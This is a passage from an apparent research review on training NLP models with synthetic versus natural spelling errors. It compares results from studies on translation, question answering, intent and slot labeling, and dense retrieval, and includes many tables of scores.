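| Wikipedia | 63.6 | 65.9 | 2.3 |
| Aspell | 37.7 | 40.3 | 2.6 |
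| Birkbeck | 29.3 | 33.3 | 4.1 |

Training on realistic typos helped in every case, but most on errors from the population they imitated. On the other three collections, the model trained on uniform typos reached 88% to 96% of the realistic model's accuracy. Accuracy varied much more with the test collection than with the type of training noise. However, the model trained on realistic typos wrongly changed more of the correct inputs, by 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points.

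The comparison may overstate the advantage of realistic typos. Kuznetsov and Urdiales drew the letters for uniform insertions and substitutions from both capitals and lowercase, so about half of the wrong letters were capitals, which people rarely type in the middle of a word. A uniform program that used only lowercase letters might have narrowed the gap.

We also can't tell how much of the gain came from sound, because the realistic typos differed from the uniform ones in the type of edit, its position and the choice of letter all at once. Kuznetsov and Urdiales later mapped their English letter confusions onto Arabic, Greek and Russian keyboards, key by key. This preserves slips between neighbouring keys but not confusions between similar sounds, because letters that share a key need not share a sound. But they tested these models on typos from the same program, so the results don't show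 how much losing the sound patterns would hurt performance on human errors.

Eger and Benz trained on phonetic noise alone, but it changed too few words to be a fair test. *Towards Robust and Generalizable Training*, a 2023 paper on extracting details such as dates and places from users' requests, separates replacing words with homophones (different words that sound the same) from random character edits. Homophone replacement imitates speech errors and always produces real words, so it would not cover "Tud" or "Trozdem".

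A direct test would train otherwise identical models on equal numbers of substitutions, with each model seeing only uniform, neighbouring-key or sound-based ones, and compare them on phonetic misspellings. Until someone runs that test, the results for spelling correction suggest that sound-based noise would bring a modest gain over uniform edits, and a larger gain only if the noise rules came from the same group of writers as the test misspellings.

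### Error sources and languages

Coverage might also explain why Karpukhin and colleagues' mixture recovered most in German, less in French and least in Czech. The three sets of natural errors came from different kinds of writing, and Belinkov and Bisk describe different mistakes in each.

Most of the French errors, which came from Wikipedia, were wrong accents, homophones and verb endings. A missing accent is a substitution ("a" for "à"), and so are some homophones ("ces" for "ses"). Verb endings that sound alike can differ by more than one edit, as in "manger" and "mangé". Many of these errors form real words.

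The German errors came from Wikipedia and learners' texts. About a third of the sample were omissions, and some phonetic errors, such as "Trozdem", also lack a letter. The German test therefore probably contained many deletions, the training edit that helped Karpukhin and colleagues' model most. But it also contained real-word errors, because researchers had collected the Wikipedia part to test whether software can tell if a word fits its context.

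The Czech errors come from learners' essays and include three kinds of substitution: wrong capitals, confusion of voiced and voiceless consonants such as "z" and "s", and missing consonant changes, as in "matke" for "matce" (a form of the word for "mother"). The essays also contain wrong inflections, wrong pronouns and colloquial forms, which are errors of grammar or style more than of spelling.

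The order of the three languages is therefore what we would expect from coverage, since German has more deletions, while French and Czech have more substitutions and grammatical errors. But this is a hypothesis drawn from only three cases, and a random guess at the order would be right one time in six.

Methods that used no random edits also worked best in German, followed by French and then Czech. Google's spell-checker recovered more in German than in French and made Czech slightly worse. When Belinkov and Bisk trained on natural errors, they recovered 99% of the loss in German, 74% in French and 72% in Czech. The German errors seem easier to repair by any method, so the match with the training edits may not explain why the mixture did best on them.

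The length of the error lists may have contributed. The 1,344 words on the German list are common enough to make up 40% of the test text, so the training data for Karpukhin and colleagues' model probably included most of the single-deletion errors in those words. The French list covers 65,156 words, many of them much rarer, so the training data would have included fewer of its errors.

The number of edits per error is a less likely cause of the gap between German and Czech, because Bexte and colleagues found averages of 1.34 for learners of German and 1.35 for Czech. But their Czech texts came from a different collection, and they left out grammatical errors, which may be where the two languages differ most. The Czech training data were also the smallest of the three sets. A study could avoid all these differences between languages if it sorted the errors within one language by type of edit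 and measured the share of loss recovered for each type.

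## Noise rate, training recipe and character encoder as rival explanations

The choice of training edits explains part of the gap between the two translation studies, but the studies also differed in other ways. The next table compares how they trained.

| | Belinkov and Bisk | Karpukhin and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Words altered in training | Every word the rule allows | 40% |
| Noisy training text | One fixed copy for each kind of noise | New errors on each pass |
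| Mixtures | One kind of noise per sentence | One kind of edit per word |
| Edits | Swaps, two kinds of scramble, keyboard errors | Deletions, insertions, random substitutions, swaps |
| Translation network | Recurrent (LSTM) | Transformer |
| Source encoder | Character CNN, 25 numbers per letter | Character CNN, 256 numbers per letter |

### Recurrent network or transformer

The difference between LSTMs and transformers is probably not the main cause of the gap. A transformer might be better at working out a misspelled word from the words around it, because it connects every word directly to every other, whereas an LSTM reads one word at a time. But that advantage should also appear without noise training, and it did not in German, where the comparison is fair because both tests had misspellings in about 40% of words. Belinkov and Bisk's clean-trained LSTM fell from 34.8 to 14.0 BLEU, and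 Karpukhin and colleagues' clean-trained transformer fell from 34.2 to 12.5.

Karpukhin and colleagues' transformer may learn more from noisy training text than Belinkov and Bisk's network does. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou trained a network similar to Belinkov and Bisk's on random substitutions, insertions, deletions and swaps. It recovered 20% of the loss in German, compared with 8% for Belinkov and Bisk's mixture of full scrambles and keyboard errors and 50% for Karpukhin and colleagues' mixture. The choice of edits therefore seems to matter even when the network stays much the same, but it may account for only 12 of the 42 percentage points between Belinkov and Bisk's result and Karpukhin and colleagues'. The other 30 could come from the transformer, the noise rate, fresh noise or some smaller difference in training.

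### Noise rate

Belinkov and Bisk's training text for full scrambles and keyboard errors contained hardly any correct words. A model trained on it has little opportunity to learn to use correct words to interpret a misspelled one nearby, although about 60% of the words in the German natural test are correct. The model can also specialize completely in one kind of noise, since normal spelling is rare in its training text.

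On clean text, the German models trained on these two kinds of noise scored only one or two points below the clean-trained model, which suggests that this specialization had limits. They could handle correctly spelled words that were rare in their training data, but not natural misspellings.

Karpukhin and colleagues' ablation varies the noise rate as well as the type of edit, so the mixture's larger gain may come partly from having more noise. The next table shows some of the runs' gains over clean training, measured on natural German errors.

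| Training noise | Words altered | Gain in BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deletions only | 10% | 4.90 |
| Insertions only | 10% | 2.51 |
| Mixture without deletions | 30% or 40% | 2.47 |
| Mixture without swaps | 30% or 40% | 10.58 |
| Full mixture | 40% | 10.85 |

Karpukhin and colleagues do not say whether the 10% of words that the removed family would have altered stayed clean or were divided among the other three families.

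Either way, the noise rate can't fully explain the gains. The mixture without deletions altered at least three times as many words as deletions alone but produced only half the gain. The mixture without deletions and the mixture without swaps presumably altered the same share of words, yet their gains differ by more than 8 points.

These runs don't show how much a higher rate adds once the training includes useful edits. Deletions alone gained 4.90 points, and deletions in 40% of words might have gained 6 or 10. Some of the mixture's advantage seems to come from variety, because removing insertions lowered the score by 4.53 points and removing substitutions lowered it by 3.11. If the program left the words it would have given those edits unchanged, the lower rate could explain part of these drops, but removing swaps reduced the rate just as much and lowered the score by only 0.27. If the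 program instead used the remaining edit types on those words, the rate did not change. A run with deletions in 40% of words and another with the full mixture in 10% would separate the effect of rate from that of variety.

A close match between training and test noise rates is also an unlikely explanation. Training altered 40% of words and the German test altered 39% at its highest setting, but the same model recovered a slightly larger share of the loss when only 10% of the test words were misspelled. Heigold and colleagues likewise found that the density of training noise mattered little for tagging.

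Heavy noise is a more convincing explanation for the damage to clean text. When Belinkov and Bisk misspelled every German word on their list, the clean score fell by 9 points. In *Revisiting Robust Neural Machine Translation*, Passban, Saladi and Liu (2020) took errors from Belinkov and Bisk's published lists but misspelled only one word per sentence, in half of the training sentences. That is about 2% of words, judging by the length of their test sentences. Their German-to-English subword model gained 0.4 BLEU on clean text. The comparison is rough, because they had about 20 times as many training sentences and started from a model already trained on clean text. *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* gives the risk to clean text as a reason to choose the amount of noise carefully.

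### Fixed and fresh noise

Suppose the German word "Eltern" ("parents") occurs ten times in the training text, and training makes 20 passes over it. With one fixed noisy copy, as in Belinkov and Bisk's experiment, the model trains on at most ten different misspellings of the word, 20 times each. With fresh noise on each pass, as in Karpukhin and colleagues' experiment, it trains on the correct spelling about 120 times and on a misspelling about 80 times. Those 80 misspellings would take more than 40 different forms, probably including every form with one letter missing.

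A model trained on a fixed noisy copy of the data could memorize particular misspellings instead of learning to tolerate errors in general. Fresh noise makes that harder, so it could improve transfer even with the same kinds of edits and the same noise rate. But neither study compared fixed with fresh noise, so the evidence is indirect.

Belinkov and Bisk's results show that a model can learn one kind of synthetic noise from a fixed noisy copy of the training text. Training on a fixed copy of fully scrambled German recovered almost all the performance lost on a scrambled test text. Memorization can't explain this well, because synthetic noise raised the share of test words that were absent from training. With natural errors, that share was similar to the share in clean text, so memorization could explain much more of the success of training on them.

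*BPE-Dropout* (2019) provides some evidence that varied training input can partly protect a model against typos without imitating them. It randomly skips some byte-pair encoding merges during training, so the model sees the same correctly spelled word split into different tokens. This raised translation scores by 1.6 to 2.3 BLEU on text with random deletions, insertions and substitutions, even though the training text contained no added misspellings. The improvement on the original test text was usually modest. This evidence is limited to subword models and synthetic errors.

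### What the character filters learned

The encoder could explain why training on one kind of noise fails to help with another. A character CNN has a limited set of filters, and different kinds of noise may require incompatible solutions from them. Belinkov and Bisk looked for signs of this in the filters' weights.

A filter has six weights for each of the 25 components of a letter's vector, one for each position in its window. The filter is sensitive to letter order unless those six weights are equal. If they are equal, it just adds up the letters, and "noise" and "nosie" produce the same response when the whole word fits in the window.

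Belinkov and Bisk measured this with the variance of the six weights, averaged over all 1,000 filters:

V(d) = (1/1000) × Σ Var(w(f,d,1), …, w(f,d,6))

Here w(f,d,p) is the weight that filter f gives to component d at position p, and the sum runs over the filters. This gives 25 averages for each model. A value near zero means that letter order has almost no effect on how the filters respond to that component.

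The filter weights had much lower variances after training on full scrambles than after any other training. They were nearly uniform, so the network had learned something like meanChar, the encoder that averages the letters of a word. Training on keyboard errors and natural errors produced high variances, which also differed more from one component to another. Training on a mixture of all three kinds of noise produced variances in between.

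This fits the translation results, in which training on scrambles did not protect against keyboard errors, or vice versa. Belinkov and Bisk speculate that in the model trained on the mixture, different filters handle different kinds of noise. The averages can't confirm this, because 1,000 filters with similar intermediate values could produce the same average as two specialized groups. The variance would also fall if training made all the weights smaller. The synthetic training noise contained no deletions or insertions, so the analysis doesn't show how filters adapt to them.

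### Tolerance to shifted letters

Karpukhin and colleagues conjecture that training on deletions and insertions makes the character CNN more robust to shifted letters. A simple version of this idea would be that some edits break more of a word's letter patterns than others, so the model learns more from them.

The word "whale" shows why that version fails. With a "#" marking each end, it becomes "#whale#", which has five three-character windows: "#wh", "wha", "hal", "ale" and "le#". The next table shows which windows remain after an edit, and the gain in German from training on that family of edits alone.

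| Edit | Result | Windows that survive | Gain in BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insert a letter after "h" | whxale | #wh, ale, le# | +2.51 |
| Delete "a" | whle | #wh, le# | +4.90 |
| Replace "a" | whzle | #wh, le# | −0.50 |
| Swap "h" and "a" | wahle | le# | +1.55 |

Deleting "a" leaves the same two windows intact as replacing it does, but training on deletions gave the largest gain and training on substitutions gave a small loss. Deletions and substitutions also destroy equal numbers of windows when the filter is wider. For a filter that covers k letters, in the middle of a long word with no repeated patterns, a deletion or a substitution destroys k windows, a swap destroys k + 1, and an insertion destroys k − 1.

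A deletion also moves the rest of the word one place to the left, but this shift doesn't matter because this encoder treats an intact window the same in any position.

The conjecture therefore has to depend on what the broken windows contain. In "whle", the "h" and "l" are next to each other, whereas in "whzle" they are as far apart as in "while". Training on deletions exposes the filters to letters that have moved closer together, and training on substitutions does not. This account is reasonable, but nobody has tested it separately from the simpler explanations that people often leave out letters and that each word has few possible deletions. Repeating the ablation with a subword model would help, because if deletions ranked first there too, the result would not need an explanation based on character filters.

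### Different encoders with the same training noise

Both translation studies used a character CNN, though not identical versions, so the type of encoder can't explain why their results differ. That choice of encoder may still limit how far either result applies to other models. Several researchers have changed the encoder or tokenizer while keeping the training noise the same.

Passban and colleagues gave three transformers the same light training on natural errors. One model read the source text as whole words, one as subword tokens and one as single characters. The table gives their BLEU scores on test text with 30% of the words misspelled.

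| Direction | Source units | Clean text, before | Noisy text, before | Noisy text, after | Share of loss recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German to English | Words | 25.9 | 12.0 | 25.8 | 99% |
| German to English | Subwords | 28.0 | 11.5 | 27.5 | 97% |
| German to English | Characters | 26.6 | 15.9 | 26.5 | 99% |
| English to German | Words | 28.5 | 6.0 | 17.8 | 52% |
| English to German | Subwords | 28.5 | 11.9 | 21.8 | 60% |
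| English to German | Characters | 26.1 | 15.0 | 23.4 | 75% |

The training and test errors came from the same lists, so these gains reflect matched training rather than transfer. In German, the word model almost certainly memorized the misspellings, because it takes whole words as input and has no access to their letters. The German list has only about 3,400 misspellings, and each would appear several hundred times on average in one pass over the training data.

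For English source text, smaller units helped the models recover more of the loss. But after noise training, the subword model still scored higher until more than 20% of the test words were misspelled, because it translated clean text better.

Passban and colleagues also tested a transformer with a character CNN, but trained it only on clean text. At the 30% noise rate, it kept 43% of its clean score in German and 44% in English, almost the same as the subword model's 41% and 42%. The model that read single characters kept about 60%. The character CNN therefore gave little protection by itself, which makes it less likely that Karpukhin and colleagues' gains came from the encoder alone.

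*ByT5* (2021) compares its byte-level model, also called ByT5, with mT5, a subword model with the same number of parameters, on natural language inference in many languages. The next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost to noise, without noise training and after matched training, with the share of the loss recovered in brackets.

| Noise | mT5 (subwords) | ByT5 (bytes) |
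| --- | --- | --- |
| Delete 10% of characters | 18.3 → 10.2 (44%) | 11.4 → 8.2 (28%) |
| Repeat 20% of characters | 12.3 → 8.5 (31%) | 5.9 → 4.1 (31%) |
| Capitals with spaces between them | 34.4 → 32.0 (7%) | 24.4 → 8.7 (64%) |
| All capitals | 8.1 → 7.0 (14%) | 1.7 → 1.5 (12%) |
| Random capitals | 19.2 → 25.7 (−34%) | 5.9 → 1.5 (75%) |

The byte-level model lost less accuracy than the subword model in every test, but noise training did not always recover a larger share of its loss. On deletions, the kind of noise most relevant to typos, the subword model recovered a larger share, although it still ended up further below its clean score. The byte-level model learned much more from spaced or random capitals, which break up almost every token.

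Other comparisons give conflicting results on whether the encoder matters before noise training or only afterwards. *MANTa* (2022) introduces a model that learns how to group bytes and compares it with ByT5 and the subword model T5 on random byte deletions, insertions and replacements. Without noise training, the three performed similarly. After training on the noise, MANTa did as well as ByT5 at every noise level, while T5 got worse quickly as the noise increased.

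*CharacterBERT* (2020) compared a version of BERT that uses a character CNN with one that uses subword tokens, applying Karpukhin and colleagues' four kinds of edit to medical text. On clean text, the two models were less than one point apart. With typos in 40% of the test words, the character model was about five points ahead, and it kept an advantage after both models had trained on the same noise. *CharBERT* (2020) also found that a model with added character information lost less accuracy on typos than a BERT model trained on adversarial misspellings with the same pretraining data.

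Changing the encoder may help more than noise training. Tao and colleagues trained BERT to give a sentence and its misspelled version similar vectors. With 10% of characters replaced, BERT kept 52% of its clean score without this training and 59% with it. Their character-level model kept 70% without noise training.

Character models have a more limited advantage on natural text. *Noisy UGC Translation at the Character Level* (2021) compares character and subword translation models on user-generated text with annotated errors. The character model did better mainly on missing accents, which change only one letter of a word.

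Most of these experiments measure robustness without noise training or after matched training. Heigold and colleagues' tagging experiments came closer to measuring transfer. Their letter-based models, whether built with an LSTM or a character CNN, were more robust to unfamiliar noise than the subword model. The LSTM may have been slightly better on substitutions and the CNN on swaps and scrambles, but they think these differences are probably not significant. Access to letters therefore seems to matter more for transfer than convolutional filters do, at least for these three kinds of noise. They did not test deletions or insertions, where Karpukhin and colleagues expect the filters to matter most.

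## Results on misspellings that people made

Most results on natural misspellings so far come from lookup tables of errors that people made, but a program decided where to put those errors in the text. Other studies come closer to ordinary use by testing models on questions that people retyped, real search queries, or sentences that users submitted to a translation website.

### What a lookup table measures

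Belinkov and Bisk's program chose among a word's recorded misspellings with equal probability. If "teh" and "thhe" were the only recorded misspellings of "the", the program would produce each half the time, even if people wrote "teh" 99 times for every "thhe". Rare misspellings are probably odder than common ones, so sampling them equally may make the test harder than real text.

The table also determines which words contain errors. In German, it has entries for about 40% of all words in the text, but only 25% of words with more than four letters. The injected errors therefore fall largely on short, common words, although writers probably have more trouble with long and unfamiliar ones. This makes the test easier for a noise-trained model, because its training data included many misspelled forms of the common words.

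Injection also treats each word separately from the rest of the sentence. But someone who confuses "their" and "there" may do so only in certain phrases, and someone in a hurry may make several errors close together.

Belinkov and Bisk misspelled between 40% and 51% of words, which is far more than in ordinary text. *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts* (Náplava, Popel and colleagues, 2021) gives error rates for ten collections of text that annotators had corrected. The lowest is 4.7% of words, in essays by native English-speaking students, and the highest is 22.1%, in essays by learners of Czech. These rates include errors of grammar and punctuation, so the share of misspelled words is lower. Belinkov and Bisk's high rate probably affects how much performance a model loses more than the share of that loss that training recovers, since Karpukhin and colleagues' German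 model recovered about half the loss at error rates of both 10% and 39%.

A different problem is that a model can memorize the test misspellings during training if both sets of errors come from the same table. Belinkov and Bisk's noisy German training text has about 1.5 million misspelled words but only about 3,400 different misspellings, so each occurs about 440 times on average. The average is about 60 for Czech and 12 for French, and training on natural errors recovered less of the loss in those two languages. But the Czech model did no better than the French one, so repetition can't be the whole explanation.

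Belinkov and Bisk acknowledge in a footnote that some replacements inevitably occur in both the training and the test text, but say this did not lower the share of test words that were absent from training.

This shows that the vocabulary of the misspelled test text was not unusually familiar. But it also suggests that the model had already seen nearly all the test misspellings, because many new ones would have raised the share of unseen words, as synthetic noise did.

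Memorization inflates only the scores of models that trained on the table. Models trained only on random edits could not have memorized it, so their results on injected errors fairly measure transfer, at least to errors of this kind.

### Questions that people retyped

Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues (2021), in *NoiseQA*, classify human misspellings as synthetic noise when a program inserts them into text, because they then appear outside their original context. To collect natural errors, they asked three people to retype 1,190 English questions from a question-answering benchmark. The typists could see the original question but not their own typing, so they could not correct mistakes. The retyped version differed from the original by at least one character in 51.6% of the questions.

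The answer to each question is a short piece of text in a Wikipedia paragraph, and the paragraphs have no added errors. For comparison, Ravichander and colleagues also made a synthetic version of the questions, in which each word had a 25% chance of having one letter replaced by a neighbouring letter in the same keyboard row.

The four models tested had no noise training. BiDAF and BiDAF-ELMo are older networks that take both letters and words as input, while BERT and RoBERTa take subword tokens. The scores are F1, which here measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

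| Model | Clean questions | Keyboard generator | Retyped questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BiDAF | 71.96 | 57.78 | 68.33 |
| BiDAF-ELMo | 75.38 | 63.80 | 73.32 |
| BERT | 84.66 | 73.64 | 81.84 |
| RoBERTa | 84.42 | 76.97 | 83.37 |

On average, the generated errors lowered the score by 11.1 points and the retyping errors by 2.4. Ravichander and colleagues attribute the difference to error density, which explains most of it. The generator changed 24% of words and the typists changed about 7%. For each 1% of words changed, the generated errors still lowered the score more, by about 0.46 points compared with 0.32 for the retyping errors.

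The four models rank in the same order on generated errors and on retyped questions. BERT and RoBERTa score almost the same on clean questions, but RoBERTa does better on both kinds of error. Generated errors may therefore be good enough for choosing between models, even if they exaggerate how much scores will drop in practice.

Ravichander and colleagues also ran a lookup-table test, which allows a rough check on injected errors. From Wikipedia's list of common misspellings, they kept 1,742 that looked like typing slips and put them into 2,716 questions that each contained at least one listed word. BERT scored 78.6, which they report as a drop of 6.1 points. In the retyping test, BERT lost 2.8 points on average, but nearly half of the questions were unchanged, so the loss on the changed ones must have averaged about 5.5 points.

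The two figures are close, which suggests that an injected misspelling lowers the score on a question about as much as a real one does. On this evidence, lookup-table tests are least realistic in how many words and sentences they alter. The comparison is rough because the drop of 6.1 points seems to be measured from the clean score on the smaller set of 1,190 questions.

Ravichander and colleagues then trained BERT on both clean and noisy questions. They tried three types of noise, only one of which involved spelling. For speech noise, one program read questions aloud and another transcribed them. For translation noise, a program translated questions into German and back. The paper gives two slightly different scores on generated errors for BERT trained without noise, and the next table uses the one reported with these experiments.

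| Training noise | Clean questions | Keyboard generator | Retyped questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 84.66 | 74.43 | 81.84 |
| Spelling | 83.89 | 78.83 | 82.22 |
| Speech | 83.41 | 76.65 | 82.43 |
| Translation | 83.17 | 72.29 | 81.05 |
| All three | 80.64 | 77.63 | 78.55 |

Training on spelling noise recovered 43% of the loss on generated errors but only 13% on retyped questions. It also lowered the clean score by 0.77 points, twice as much as it raised the score on retyped questions. When only exactly correct answers count, it recovered 51% of the loss on generated errors and 30% on retyped questions.

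Even the small gain on retyped questions may have little to do with spelling. Training on speech noise, which contains no typing errors, gave a slightly larger gain. Ravichander and colleagues found that this training made BERT more robust to missing punctuation and missing function words such as "the", so it may have made the model rely less on the exact form of a question. Running a spell-checker over typed questions added 1.41 points, more than training on any of the kinds of noise did. That figure seems to be for the retyped questions, in which case the spell-checker recovered half the loss.

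Retyping gives errors a realistic context and rate, but it leaves out a large class of errors, those made by people who don't know how to spell a word, because the typists could see the correct spelling. Ravichander and colleagues found 124 errors in 150 questions that people had written on Yahoo! Answers, excluding deliberate spellings such as "thanx". They judged only 31 to be typing slips. Missing or extra apostrophes were the most common errors, at 55. In only one error had the writer hit a neighbouring key instead of the right one, which is the only kind of error their keyboard generator makes.

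### Misspelled requests to dialogue systems

A dialogue system has to work out what a user wants and pick out the details. In "book a flight from San Jose to NYC", the intent is to book a flight, and the two cities fill the departure and arrival slots. Sengupta, Krone and Mansour (2021), in *On the Robustness of Intent Classification and Slot Labeling*, trained BERT for both tasks on two standard data sets, ATIS (questions about air travel) and Snips (requests to a voice assistant).

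The test replaced 15% of words with misspellings from public collections of human errors. This is lookup-table injection again, but at a more plausible rate than in the translation studies. The misspellings hardly affected intent classification, because a misspelled word rarely changes what the whole sentence is about. On ATIS, accuracy fell from 98.8% to 97.3%. Slot labeling suffered more, with F1 on ATIS falling from 95.6 to 86.5. The model was more likely to miss the time of day in "nite" than the day of the week in "suntday".

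A program generated the training misspellings; they were not taken from the test collections. It changed 20% of words, choosing edits based on keyboard layout and error probabilities calculated from natural data. Training on these misspellings raised slot F1 on the misspelled ATIS requests from 86.5 to 94.6, recovering 89% of the F1 lost to misspellings. On Snips, F1 rose from 91.2 to between 94.9 and 95.3, depending on which of the paper's tables one uses, recovering 73% to 80% of the loss. Scores on clean text changed by no more than about a tenth of a point.

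These are among the largest gains on human misspellings from any synthetic noise. But Sengupta and colleagues did not train a model on edits with equal probabilities, so the experiment doesn't show whether random edits would have done as well. Slot labeling may also be easier than translation, because a model only needs to recognize "suntday" as a day to label it correctly.

They also trained models on kinds of noise other than misspellings and tested them on the same misspelled requests. The table gives slot F1.

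| Training | ATIS | Snips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No noise | 86.5 | 91.2 |
| Misspellings | 94.6 | 94.9 |
| Abbreviations | 90.0 | 92.7 |
| Words in capitals | 88.4 | 91.5 |
| Synonyms | 87.7 | 91.2 |
| Paraphrases | 85.9 | 88.1 |
| Random splits of correct words | 92.7 | 92.2 |

The abbreviations came from a list of common ones and from rules that drop vowels ("ppl" for "people") or replace words with numerals ("2" for "to"). Training on them recovered 38% of the loss on ATIS and 29% on Snips, although the noise and the test had quite different purposes. Sengupta and colleagues think that abbreviations help because they familiarize the model with the fragments into which the tokenizer splits unusual words. This would also explain why synonyms and paraphrases, which consist of ordinary words, helped little or not at all.

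The last row supports their explanation. In that experiment, the training text contained no errors, but a program sometimes split correct words at a random point before tokenizing them. For example, "fly" became "f" and "ly" or "fl" and "y" about a third of the time. This recovered 68% of the loss on ATIS without any information about how people misspell. However, it recovered only 20% on Snips and lowered average slot F1 on clean requests by 1.7 points on ATIS and 3.1 on Snips.

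Transfer also worked in the other direction. Sengupta and colleagues asked trained staff to rewrite about 100 requests from each data set with abbreviations, such as "tix" for "tickets". Training on misspellings raised slot F1 on these abbreviated requests from 78.0 to 87.8 for ATIS and from 88.1 to 91.3 for Snips. The staff chose abbreviations to suit each sentence, so in this respect they are more natural than the injected misspellings.

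The stage of training at which noise was added made a large difference. Sengupta and colleagues also gave BERT 9,500 more steps of general pretraining on text with synthetic misspellings, then trained it on clean requests. This raised slot F1 on misspelled requests by only 0.3 points on ATIS and 0.7 on Snips.

### Real search queries

In dense retrieval, a model turns the query and every passage in a collection into vectors, then returns the passages whose vectors are closest to the query's. A typo changes the query's vector and can put it closer to those of the wrong passages. Because queries are short, they contain few other words to make up for a misspelled one.

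Several groups have trained such models on generated typos and tested them on DL-Typo, a set of 60 misspelled queries from real users with manually corrected versions. In *Typo-Robust Representation Learning for Dense Retrieval*, Tasawong, Ponwitayarat and colleagues (2023) compared four ways of training on typos. Their program generates typos by inserting, deleting or substituting a random letter, swapping two adjacent letters, or replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. Karpukhin and colleagues' mixture has the same types of typo except the keyboard errors.

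The simplest method trains the model to find the right passage for both clean and misspelled queries. The contrastive method also moves the vector of a misspelled query closer to that of the clean query and farther from those of other queries. Self-teaching trains the model to give each passage the same score for the misspelled query as for the clean one. Tasawong and colleagues' own method, dual self-teaching, adds the reverse task of finding the right query for a passage, and uses 40 misspelled versions of each query.

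They tested every model on two sets of queries, using the same 8.8 million passages for both. The first set has 6,980 queries from MS MARCO, a large search benchmark, with typos from the same program that produced the training typos, so it tests the kind of noise used in training. The second set, DL-Typo, contains typos that people made, so it tests whether the training transfers to real misspellings.

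Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) scores a query 1 if the first relevant passage is at the top of the results, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on. nDCG@10 is based on all the relevant passages in the first ten results, with more weight on those near the top. The next table shows the share of loss recovered, calculated from the scores of Tasawong and colleagues. CharacterBERT is a version of BERT that builds word vectors from letters.

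| Model | Training method | Generated typos (MRR) | Real typos (nDCG@10) | Real typos (MRR) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | Simple noise training | 45% | 30% | 22% |
| BERT | Noise training with contrastive loss | 48% | 27% | 24% |
| BERT | Self-teaching | 50% | 29% | 21% |
| BERT | Dual self-teaching | 62% | 38% | 29% |
| CharacterBERT | Simple noise training | 60% | 39% | 44% |
| CharacterBERT | Noise training with contrastive loss | 64% | 53% | 57% |
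| CharacterBERT | Self-teaching | 70% | 54% | 53% |
| CharacterBERT | Dual self-teaching | 79% | 70% | 80% |

Training on random edits helped with real typos in every case. With BERT, the share of lost performance it recovered on real typos was about half to two thirds of the share it recovered on generated typos. With CharacterBERT, the gap between real and generated typos was smaller, and it almost disappeared with the best method.

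BERT and CharacterBERT scored about the same on queries with real typos until they were trained on noise. Without noise training, typos lowered nDCG@10 from 0.682 to 0.276 for BERT and from 0.643 to 0.268 for CharacterBERT. After noise training with dual self-teaching, BERT scored 0.432 on the misspelled queries and CharacterBERT scored 0.529.

The exact figures are unreliable because there were only 60 queries. Simple noise training raised BERT's MRR on real typos by 0.099, about the gain from moving the right passage from unranked to first place for six queries. The same training lowered MRR on the corrected versions of these queries from 0.873 to 0.806 but left nDCG@10 unchanged.

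Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas (2024), in *Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers Against Typos via Multi-Positive Contrastive Learning*, retrained some of the same models, which gives an idea of how much the results vary. Their BERT with dual self-teaching scored 0.259 on generated typos, where Tasawong and colleagues report 0.260, but its nDCG@10 on DL-Typo was 0.412 instead of 0.432. A difference of 0.02 between two training methods on DL-Typo is therefore no reason to prefer one of them.

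Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas compare five BERT models trained on random typos. All five improved on real typos, but each recovered a smaller share of the lost performance there than on generated typos. The best model recovered 63% on generated typos and 39% on real ones, and the weakest recovered 16% and 5%. The models ranked in the same order on both tests, so generated typos seem to be a good guide to which method is better, but not to how much it will help.

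The lower shares on real typos might mean that random edits imitate human ones poorly, or they might reflect which words people misspell. *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings* (Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas, 2022), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, supports the second explanation. They trained BERT on a mix of random edits, keyboard errors and common human misspellings from a dictionary, and tested it on the same mix. The results don't measure transfer, because the dictionary was available in both training and testing. However, the researchers also changed which words they misspelled while keeping the types of error the same.

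| Words with typos | MRR without noise training | MRR with noise training | Share of loss recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any word | 15.1 | 22.0 | 53% |
| Any word except very common ones such as "the" | 11.8 | 18.5 | 41% |
| Words from phrases that also occur in the right passage | 10.5 | 16.5 | 34% |

The model trained without typos scored 28.1 on clean queries (MRR × 100). Phrases that occur in both the query and the passage matter most for finding the passage, and they are often names, such as "president of the united states". Typos in these phrases lowered the score more, and noise training recovered less of the loss, even though the model had trained on the same kinds of error. Performance also fell steadily as the misspelled words became rarer in the training data.

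A program that inserts typos at random puts many of them in words that hardly matter. If people more often misspell names and other unusual words, a model will recover less of its lost performance on real queries, even when it was trained on the same kinds of edits. DL-Typo is too small to separate the two explanations.

The 2022 experiments also show that noise training does more than teach a model to skip words it doesn't recognize. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas deleted the misspelled words from the queries and gave the remaining words to the clean-trained model. This worked almost as well as noise training when the deleted words were unimportant, but much worse when they were important, so the noise-trained model must recover some of the meaning of the misspelled words.

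In NoiseQA, too, the damage depended on which words were misspelled. Misspelling every function word in the questions lowered BERT's score by 6.7 points, and misspelling every noun and adjective lowered it by 11.7. Results from a lookup table that covers mainly short, common words will therefore tend to understate the damage per error and overstate how much of it training can repair.

### Error models fitted to corrected text

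Náplava and colleagues went furthest in imitating human errors. They calculated how often each kind of error occurs in English, Czech, German and Russian texts in which annotators had marked and corrected every mistake. They then built KaziText, a program that introduces errors into clean text at the same rates.

The program makes eight kinds of change: it can remove accents, change capitals, misspell words, replace prefixes and suffixes, change punctuation, add or remove spaces, reorder words, and replace common phrases with others that writers confuse with them. To misspell a word, it inserts, deletes, replaces or swaps letters, or substitutes a similarly spelled real word. Each group of writers, such as native students or second-language learners, has its own profile of error frequencies. Náplava and colleagues took the training and testing profiles from different parts of each collection.

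They first measured how much these errors harm models with no noise training. The tasks were grammatical analysis, name recognition, Czech-to-English translation, answering questions about a text, and several sentence-classification tasks. Performance fell roughly in proportion to the number of errors, but much more on some tasks than on others. A program that reduces words to their dictionary forms made 20 times as many mistakes on text with Czech learners' errors as on clean text, because it has to get every letter right. A part-of-speech tagger made 8 times as many.

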